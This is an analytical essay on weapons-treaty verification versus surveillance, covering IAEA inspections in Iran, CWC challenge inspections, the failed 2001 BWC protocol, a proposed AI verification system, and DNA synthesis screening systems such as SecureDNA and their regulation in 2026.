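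In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and very thorough monitoring of its civilian nuclear plants. Routine monitoring did not cover military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Critics attacked this gap, but Coe and Vaynman think it was probably necessary to get any deal. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year and later reduced the IAEA's access.

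On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the resolution, citing questions that Iran had left unanswered for more than six years, including the source of uranium traces at undeclared sites. In a later joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they recalled that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran.

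Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a twelve-day war that American bombers later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, has stressed the order of these events. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, Najafi (2026) said the attackers had used the board's votes to justify the war. Israel can't have planned such a campaign in a day, so the resolution did not cause the attack, but the resolution may have influenced the timing and certainly gave the attackers an argument. Najafi also protested that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even one gram of material. That objection is weaker, because the board can act without proof of diversion.

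### The spying allegations

In late June 2025 Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which it accused of giving the United States and Israel intelligence that helped them attack nuclear sites and key personnel. Future inspections would need approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and the IAEA would have to guarantee the security of nuclear sites, which it has no means of doing. The last inspectors left on 4 July. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, calls this an expulsion. The IAEA says it withdrew them for safety reasons.

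The most specific allegation came from Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chair of the parliament's national security committee, who said in July that Iran had found "suspicious espionage chips" in the shoes of IAEA inspectors. *Kayhan*, a newspaper close to Iran's leader, repeated the claim and called on the country to "blind the eyes" of Israeli and American intelligence, according to Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025). Neither Nabavian nor the newspaper, as quoted there, offered photographs, a technical analysis or the names of the inspectors.

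The IAEA does not appear to have publicly answered the claim about the shoes. Grossi responded to the broader accusation in an American television interview in June 2025, when he asked who could believe that an IAEA report had caused the war and said its contents were not new.

The evidence is far weaker for Iran than for Iraq, where the American government confirmed one of the operations. Even an honest denial from the IAEA would not settle the matter. UNSCOM's leaders apparently knew nothing of the hidden antennas in Iraq, and a foreign agency could similarly put a device in an inspector's shoe without telling the inspector. But an attacker might not need a device, because the safeguards agreement lets the IAEA give its board the details the board needs to judge compliance, and the United States sits on the board. Journalists also routinely obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran,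 often on the day member governments receive them.

### From partial return to a second war

Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections in Cairo on 9 September 2025. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to IAEA (2025). The agency's board then passed another resolution demanding access and precise information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

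The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The three European sponsors of the 2025 resolution told the board in March that they had taken no part in the attacks (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran*, 2026).

An interim agreement between Washington and Tehran in June seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said this could happen only after a final deal, as AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported. Najafi says the United States broke the agreement by resuming its attacks three weeks after it was signed.

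On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) said the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

The legal dispute is whether war can suspend safeguards. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that safe access had become "materially impossible" and cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which has articles on obligations that have become impossible to perform and on a fundamental change of circumstances. The Western sponsors quote Grossi's view that Iran cannot suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". Iran's argument is plausible for inspecting a collapsed tunnel or for inspections during a week of bombing. It is harder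 to apply to the written account of its uranium, which Iran has also withheld, because Iran could send that to Vienna without admitting inspectors.

Neither side had changed its position by the November board meeting. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. Iranian state television's Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

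Iran has not renounced safeguards. It told the IAEA in November that it was firmly committed to resuming them when conditions allowed, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential. Inspectors who have been inside Iranian enrichment plants are obvious examples of people who might seek that reward.

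### When the answer is also a target

Before the 2025 war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities". The IAEA would normally check such material every month, but it has not seen the stock since June 2025. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran announced the same month. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

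If inspectors went back to find the uranium, they would still be doing verification, because they would be checking compliance with a specific rule for a body that Iran joined, and would learn almost nothing about individual Iranians. But the United States, which has bombed the sites in question, votes on the board that receives their findings. Even if the inspectors meant only to verify compliance, they could not control how a member government used what they found.

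Iran's case is harder than Iraq's in one respect. The dangerous secrets in Iraq concerned Saddam's security, and some form of managed access might have separated them from the evidence on weapons that was kept alongside them. Inspectors in Iran need to know where the uranium is, and a government that knows this can bomb it. Even the written account that Iran owes the IAEA could serve as a target list.

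It might help if inspectors counted and sealed the containers and told the board only that all 440.9 kg was present, not where it was. Iran would still have to trust every inspector, laptop and telephone involved, which is a lot to ask after UNSCOM. Moving the uranium to another country would remove the target, but Iran would lose its main bargaining chip.

Iran's refusal is also risky for Iran. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had weapons programmes largely because they presumed it was good at hiding them. Governments could now presume something similar about Iran, and with more reason, since inspectors had measured this uranium before they lost track of it. Because of the bombing, the countries that carried it out also know less about the stockpile than they did when inspectors could visit it.

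India and Pakistan have dealt with the underlying problem more directly. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January they exchange lists of the facilities' locations. Without the promise, neither country could safely hand over its list. Iran has asked for guarantees against further strikes as a condition for talks, but these would work only if Iran believed them, and according to Najafi, the last agreement with Washington held for three weeks.

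## Chemical and biological treaties: inspectors inside private companies

The disputed sites in Iraq and Iran belonged to governments, but most of the world's chemical plants and drug factories belong to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private factories. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for it, but the United States rejected the result in 2001. Companies objected to both systems because inspectors would see valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

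### What chemical companies declare

The CWC bans chemical weapons, but it can't ban all their ingredients because industry needs many of them. For example, ink makers use thiodiglycol, which is also a starting material for mustard gas. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and limits each country to a tonne of them in total. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. Companies that handle more than a set amount declare it each year to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Large producers of other organic chemicals also have to declare their plants, since someone could convert the equipment to make weapons.

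| Category | Example | Declaration needed above (per year) | Routine inspection possible above (per year) | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 (most chemicals) | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

On a routine visit, inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't making anything on Schedule 1. DESNZ, the British ministry responsible for the treaty, tells companies that most declared sites are eligible for a visit. Government officials escort the inspectors, and India's National Authority CWC expects its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up the inspectors' doubts.

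Thresholds measured in tonnes make sense against armies but are much less useful against small groups. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after it joined the treaty in 2013, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo needed only a few kilograms of sarin, made in its own plant, to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### Managed access, step by step

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure almost hour by hour.

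1. **Request.** The accusing government identifies the site, the rule it thinks the other has broken and the information behind its concern. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. Nobody from either country may serve on the team.
2. **Notice.** The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
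3. **Perimeter.** The host has 36 hours from their arrival to bring them to the site. If the two sides disagree about its boundary, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours. Meanwhile the inspectors photograph and log the vehicles that leave.
4. **Briefing.** The host points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan saying where they want to go.
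5. **Access.** The inspectors must get in no later than 108 hours after landing, but the host may first remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict laboratory tests to whether a sample contains chemicals on the schedules. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room.
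6. **Other proof.** The host has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it withheld is innocent. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Suppose a base has twenty identical bunkers and inspectors may choose five at random to search. If only one bunker holds gas shells, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If five do, the chance of finding at least one is about 81 per cent. As in a nuclear store, random selection is much more likely to detect a large violation than a small one.

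A cheat could have five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Moving tonnes of nerve agent past the cameras in that time would be difficult, but someone could easily carry out a flask, because people and private cars leaving the site are exempt from inspection. The exemption was probably sensible for a treaty aimed at arsenals, since searching every employee would have brought it much closer to surveillance. The limit on laboratory tests is riskier, because the Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules until 2020, and before then a test for scheduled chemicals alone could have missed them.

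The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* similarly limits all inspections. Inspectors must work "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still lets them do the job effectively and on time. They may ask only for information they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Unlike the experts whom governments lent to the UN commission in Iraq, OPCW inspectors may not pass what they learn to any government.

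These rules come close to structured transparency, but they depend on inspectors obeying them. An engineer who has seen how a rival's plant works can't forget it, and under the annex, the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak a secret.

### The American dispute over warrants

American opponents of the CWC argued that it promised foreigners access that the US government had no constitutional power to give. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant if a business refused entry. An inspector can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing, by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral plan. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause, meaning evidence that the search is reasonably likely to turn up proof of a crime.

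Routine inspections fit the administrative warrant well because they check declared sites under general rules. Challenge inspections are harder to fit because they start from a foreign government's suspicion, which may rest on intelligence it won't show an American judge. The site may also belong to a company that has never declared anything.

The treaty's drafters had anticipated this. The host must give inspectors as much access as its constitutional rules on property rights and searches allow, but may not use those rules to hide a violation. The United States could therefore refuse a warrantless search and still comply, as long as it made every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. That answers the constitutional objection, though the inspectors might learn very little if a judge denied the warrant.

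Congress set the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. To keep inspections from being used for other purposes, the act bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors. Companies can seek damages from the US government for harm the inspectors cause, which partly makes up for the OPCW's lack of liability.

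The act's national-security exception is much harder to reconcile with the treaty. It lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national-security interests. Under the CWC, a host can protect military secrets through managed access, but it has no right to keep inspectors out altogether. A government with illegal weapons could hide them by copying the American exception, and the United States could hardly object. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has used the exception to refuse one.

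### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. None appears to have requested one since the report.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government used its five days to hide evidence, that government can claim to be innocent and demand an inspection in return. The United States has accused other members of violations without requesting inspections, and Cuba has done the same to the United States over the US base at Guantánamo Bay. Some officials and analysts worried years ago that the procedure would stop deterring violations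 if it stayed unused.

Members use milder procedures instead. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain formally requested clarification, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals.

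The allegations against Sudan seem to warrant stronger measures. The Washington Post reported that Sudanese authorities had built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, some members have asked for an explanation, and the OPCW has offered Sudan technical help to investigate. Sudan sits on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that Sudan will lose the seat next May. Even a challenge inspection might not settle the matter unless inspectors found the bombs, since chlorine is a common water disinfectant and appears on none of the schedules.

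Checking declared stocks was not enough in Syria either. The OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, yet President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The government that replaced Assad in December 2024 has been helping inspectors find what was left, but that work is now short of money. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

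### The biological protocol of 2001

The BWC bans germ weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. After Russia admitted this in 1992, the treaty's members began to consider inspections seriously. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol started in Geneva in January 1995, and in March 2001 their chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages.

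The draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, laboratories with the highest level of containment, vaccine factories, and some other sites that grew microbes or worked with particularly dangerous ones. Many of these belonged to companies and universities. A new organisation would have chosen some declared sites at random and sent a few inspectors for two days, with two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much the inspectors saw. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious facility, but it would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's council, whereas a challenge inspection under the CWC goes ahead unless the CWC's own council stops it. The draft's rule on intrusion nearly copied the one in the Confidentiality Annex.

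On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not help. He said the text would do little to catch or deter cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. American officials also feared that it would undermine export controls, which several governments wanted to loosen, on dangerous biological materials and equipment. That December, at the treaty's review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Formal discussion of verification did not resume for two decades.

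The government probably had secrets of its own to protect, as well as those of companies. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether anyone would notice. Officials called both projects defensive, but inspectors would have had questions about them. The factory also somewhat supported Mahley's argument, since its builders had bought ordinary commercial equipment without being noticed.

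### The drug companies' objections

PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, opposed random visits. It would accept investigations only where there was a specific suspicion and the council had voted to investigate.

Part of its case was that biological samples are unusually easy to exploit. Unlike a chemical, a microbe that makes a drug can reproduce, so a thief who takes a few cells can grow as many as they like. A company may have spent years developing that microbe. An experienced visitor might also learn a good deal from the size and layout of the equipment. Companies worried about their reputations too, because customers might remember an investigation into germ warfare long after inspectors had cleared the firm.

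Defenders of the protocol replied that drug factories already admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who saw far more than the protocol's visitors would. This was only a partial answer, because FDA inspectors work for the American government and face prosecution in American courts if they leak a trade secret, while the protocol's inspectors would have come from many countries, including those of competitors. A better reply was that a company could have kept visitors away from its secrets and refused to hand over samples. Britain and several other countries had held trial visits at working plants and concluded that managed access could protect confidential information.

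The same concessions made the protocol weaker. Specialists from American industry and laboratories, convened by the Stimson Center in 2000 and 2001, thought such small teams would struggle to recognise a violation on such short visits. The protocol's defenders thought declarations and visits would make it riskier to use a legitimate plant as cover and would give governments a reason to ask questions when something looked inconsistent, though they did not expect visitors to catch a violation in progress. This aim was much more modest than the CWC's, but the BWC had no verification system.

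### Why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not

A verification system can be both too weak and too intrusive, as Mahley complained the protocol was. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this in the case of Iraq, where inspectors needed more access to catch cheating than the host could safely give. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why some technologies are more prone to this problem than others.

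Vaynman and Volpe rate the "distinguishability" and "integration" of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian work, judging by the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Inspectors need more access when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

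| | Niche technology | Technology in use everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships, tanks: treaties with restricted inspections, or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: treaties with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

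Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms control agreements in the dead zone. The BWC is the exception, but they count it as support for their theory because it has serious verification problems.

Biology belongs in the bottom row. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the bacteria are too small to see. The accounting that works for plutonium doesn't work for bacteria. With enough food and space, one gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would become about a tonne in 20 hours, so even a missing gram would matter, and no inspector could notice a loss that small.

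The right-hand column explains less convincingly why the two treaties turned out differently. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical weapons as a niche technology because only specialised military units used them. By their own account, this was also true of biological weapons, and both the chemical and biotechnology industries extend throughout the civilian economy. The theory explains why companies in both industries wanted limits on inspectors, but not why chemical companies accepted inspections and drug companies did not.

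Money explains some of the difference between the chemical and biological treaties. The CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the American chemical industry estimated that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The industry had also helped to design the inspections, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed. The quantities involved also differ. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so a threshold in tonnes exempts most small laboratories. A useful threshold for germs would be so low that it would cover hospitals, universities and breweries.

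Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments in the dead zone should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, since others can often see an attack even if they can't see the preparations. The UN Secretary-General can already order an investigation into the alleged use of biological weapons. They acknowledge that under this approach nobody can respond until the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for a weapon with local effects, but not for a contagious disease that could spread worldwide.

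### The talks in late 2026 and the AI proposal

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group on verification and other subjects, which met in Geneva in December 2026. In a video message on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance and has no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also said that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain.

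The job of verification may also be growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures have to cover threats to agriculture and materiel, as well as risks that AI makes possible. A verification body that covered all of these would have to understand more kinds of site and persuade more companies.

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain what the system would examine or who would run it. Judging by Guterres's message, the treaty still had no working means of verification 15 months later.

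An AI system could start with public material such as scientific papers, patents, satellite images, and reports of disease outbreaks. It could compare these with the reports on laboratories and vaccine plants that BWC members are supposed to exchange every year, though many don't send them. A competent secret programme would leave few traces in these sources, so the system would probably also need records of who buys fermenters and growth media, laboratory inventories, production logs, and orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this is the commercial information that drug companies refused to show inspectors in 2001, and some of it concerns individual scientists. A sealed system that reported only specific warning signs would expose less of it, but governments would still have to agree on who built the system and what counted as a warning.

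The system would also have few examples to learn from, because only a handful of secret germ programmes are known. Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the system checks 20,000 laboratories and factories, ten of which are doing illegal work. If it catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other sites, it would flag nine guilty sites and about 400 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 45 would be real.

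That could still be useful, since 409 sites are far easier to check than 20,000. But inspectors would have to visit them, and the BWC gives them no right to do so. AI could help inspectors decide where to look, but governments and companies would still have to let them in.

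## DNA orders: checking every customer

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but many companies that make DNA to order already check every customer's order, including those from the great majority who have nothing to do with weapons. One design for these checks gives the screening service almost no information about an innocent order. DNA screening is therefore a useful test of whether covering everyone is enough to make a system surveillance.

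### What the companies sell

To order DNA, a customer sends a company a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the matching molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, cancer treatments and diagnostic tests. According to Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price was more than $10 per letter in 2002 and has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

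Governments have traditionally controlled dangerous pathogens by restricting who may hold samples. Synthetic DNA weakens that control, because somebody with the right training could use it to make a pathogen without a sample. For this reason, Acelas, Pálya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, call synthetic DNA and RNA unique among the laboratory supplies on sale. Legitimate researchers often need DNA from dangerous pathogens, for example to develop a vaccine, so companies can't refuse every order for it and have to decide which customers should get it.

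### How a company checks an order

Industry groups began exploring such checks about twenty years ago, partly so that any government requirements would be well reasoned, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2010 the American health department issued the first screening guidance from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, screen voluntarily. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that these members cover 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis.

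In conventional screening, software compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is. If the software flags an order, an employee examines the match, asks what the DNA is for, and decides whether to fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities. Acelas and colleagues cite a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate, and call cost a major barrier to wider screening.

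The MIT Media Lab, where some of SecureDNA's designers work, criticizes this method because harmless DNA often resembles a pathogen's, so experts have to examine many innocent orders one by one. It also objects that the list is public, so adding a newly discovered threat would draw attention to that threat.

### How SecureDNA hides the order and the list

SecureDNA is a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation. It compares coded fingerprints of the ordered DNA with those of hazardous sequences, so neither has to appear in readable form.

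1. **Cutting.** Software at the DNA company cuts the order into short, overlapping pieces.
2. **Disguising.** The software combines each piece with a random value that hides it, and sends the result to several computers called keyservers.
3. **Coding.** Each keyserver applies its share of a secret key and returns the result. No keyserver ever holds the whole key. In the designers' illustration there are five shares, and any three are enough.
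4. **Uncovering.** The company's software removes the random value. This leaves a fingerprint that is always the same for the same piece, as long as the key stays the same. The keyservers have seen neither the piece nor the fingerprint.
5. **Comparing.** The software sends the fingerprints to a database, which holds fingerprints of the hazards made with the same key, and the database looks for matches.
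6. **Answering.** The database replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied". It adds a signed, dated statement of which version of the list it used, so the company can later prove that it screened the order.

The keyservers are needed because the pieces are short. If ordinary fingerprints were used, a computer could fingerprint every possible piece and find which one matched. The keyservers prevent this by limiting how many fingerprints anyone can obtain. Like the query budget that Eric Drexler proposed for monitoring systems, the limit allows normal business but not a search through every possible piece.

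### What still leaks

Screening an order reveals its length to the database, and possibly whether it shares pieces with other orders. A match also reveals which group of hidden entries the order matched. The system counts matches for each certificate, the digital credential that identifies a company or machine, to detect anyone trying to work out the list.

The company that fills the order can still read the whole sequence, because it can't build the molecule without it. SecureDNA therefore adds no privacy for a customer whose supplier already screens orders on its own computers. The customer gains privacy when the supplier would otherwise send readable sequences to an outside screening service, or when the laboratory makes the DNA itself.

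Splitting the key also gives less protection if one organisation controls all the shares. In the 2024 prototype, SecureDNA ran both the keyservers and the database. The split made theft by an outsider harder, but customers still had to trust SecureDNA not to combine the shares.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers a simpler alternative, a free tool called commec that runs on the DNA company's own computers. It compares orders with two curated databases, one of hazards and one of harmless sequences. The code is open, so outsiders can examine how it works.

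| | Outside service that reads orders | commec | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can read the order?** | The DNA company and the service | The DNA company | The DNA company, or only the laboratory if it uses its own machine |
| **Who can read the hazard list?** | The service, and often the public | Anyone who downloads it | By design, nobody needs to hold all of it |
| **Who decides after a flag?** | The company's staff | The company's staff | The company's staff, or the machine automatically |

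### Who controls the list

SecureDNA's designers built the list from American, Chinese, European and other export-control lists, and added viruses that scientists have said could cause a pandemic. In principle, a scientist could add a new threat without the foundation or other contributors learning what it was. In the 2024 version, though, every entry was a publicly known hazard, so the system was not yet using that protection.

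A secret list is harder to audit, which was also a central objection to Apple's plan to scan photographs on phones. If an intelligence agency secretly added a rival country's experimental vaccine to the list, each match would reveal which company or machine was making it. Such abuse would matter a good deal to industry, but DNA orders reveal much less about politics, religion or private life than the contents of a phone, so governments have less reason to abuse DNA screening than phone scanning.

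### How often innocent orders raise a flag

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on anonymised orders for more than 150,000 pieces of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. About 96 per cent had no match of any kind, and more than 99 per cent passed. The system would have refused 0.41 per cent.

The designers report no random false alarms, in the narrow sense that every refused sequence was closely related to the hazard it matched. None of the sequences ordered for storing computer data raised a flag. But the suppliers had already made this DNA for real customers, presumably nearly all of them legitimate. If so, the system would have turned away roughly 600 harmless orders, at least until somebody showed a permit. In nearly two-fifths of the refusals, the DNA came from a relative of a listed pathogen, not the pathogen itself.

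That is still a small burden. The designers estimate that SecureDNA would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. However, the test is their own, and it measures how rarely the system inconveniences ordinary customers, not how reliably it stops dangerous ones.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy has moved from recommending screening towards requiring it. The health department's revised guidance in the Federal Register (2023) recommended screening for regulated organisms and toxins, and eventually for every sequence that contributes to disease. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) was meant "to encourage providers" to adopt checks that others could verify. Under the framework, suppliers to federally funded researchers vouched for their own compliance.

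The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from "Adherent Suppliers" on a public list kept by the health department. These suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

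An institution that violates the new policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. But the policy takes effect in stages and will not be fully in force until October 2027. It doesn't bind privately funded buyers, and a later president could revise it. NIST also has no guaranteed funding for its part, a concern Drew Endy of Stanford raised in comments reported by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

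Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a market-wide law because firms that screen orders now have to compete with firms that avoid the expense. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed in June, also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

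Britain still relies on guidance that its science ministry issued in 2024. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, classify it as voluntary but expect revisions to lead towards certification or licensing. The guidance covers sellers of DNA and some sellers of specialised ingredients for DNA synthesis. British law separately requires a licence to acquire certain animal pathogens, although it isn't always clear how that applies to DNA taken from them.

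The European Union controls exports of DNA that can "endow or enhance pathogenicity", a phrase that Carter and colleagues say does not clearly identify which sequences it covers. A 2023 French order is more precise, specifying sequence lengths and named genes. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would legally require screening across the EU. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

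### Checking the order and checking the person

Comparing a sequence with a list is much closer to verification than to surveillance, even when providers do it for every order. The order serves as a declaration, and the software checks only whether it contains DNA on the list. With SecureDNA, an order that doesn't match reveals little more to the screener than its length.

The customer check is more intrusive. The company has to judge whether customers are who they claim to be and whether to trust them, and it can always collect more evidence. Carter and colleagues compared the British guidance, the 2024 American framework, the industry consortium's rules and an international standard. All four call for companies to verify every customer's identity. IBBIS's form for new customers has fields for a name, email address, telephone number, shipping address, institution and website. Under its instructions,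 the company should check the name against government watchlists and the address against a map.

When someone orders a sequence of concern, the company checks further. It may ask for a video call or identity documents, along with publications, grants or approval from a biosafety officer, who is responsible for laboratory safety at the customer's institution. The British and industry rules mention government identity documents for these orders, but the 2024 American framework and the international standard did not.

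Such a file fits David Lyon's definition of surveillance, since the company pays routine attention to personal details for the sake of protection. Checking everyone is a poor sign of surveillance here, because the comparison run on every order can reveal almost nothing about the customer, and the most detailed inquiry covers only the few customers who order something on the list.

Companies can't just stop checking customers, because the same DNA may be routine for a vaccine laboratory and alarming in an order from an unknown buyer. SecureDNA's designers propose checking whether the laboratory has permission for the DNA, so that companies needn't judge a researcher's whole career. A biosafety officer would approve a list of hazards that the laboratory may work with and issue a digital certificate. The laboratory's researchers could then order that DNA automatically, using a physical security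 key that costs $20 to $30. The system would still notify the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact whenever somebody used the certificate to order a public hazard.

### Sharing refusals and keeping records

If a company that refuses a suspicious order tells other suppliers, they can look more closely at the same customer. But if the refusal was a mistake, those suppliers could also turn the researcher away, and the researcher might never learn why. Customers also don't want their own competitors to find out what they are developing.

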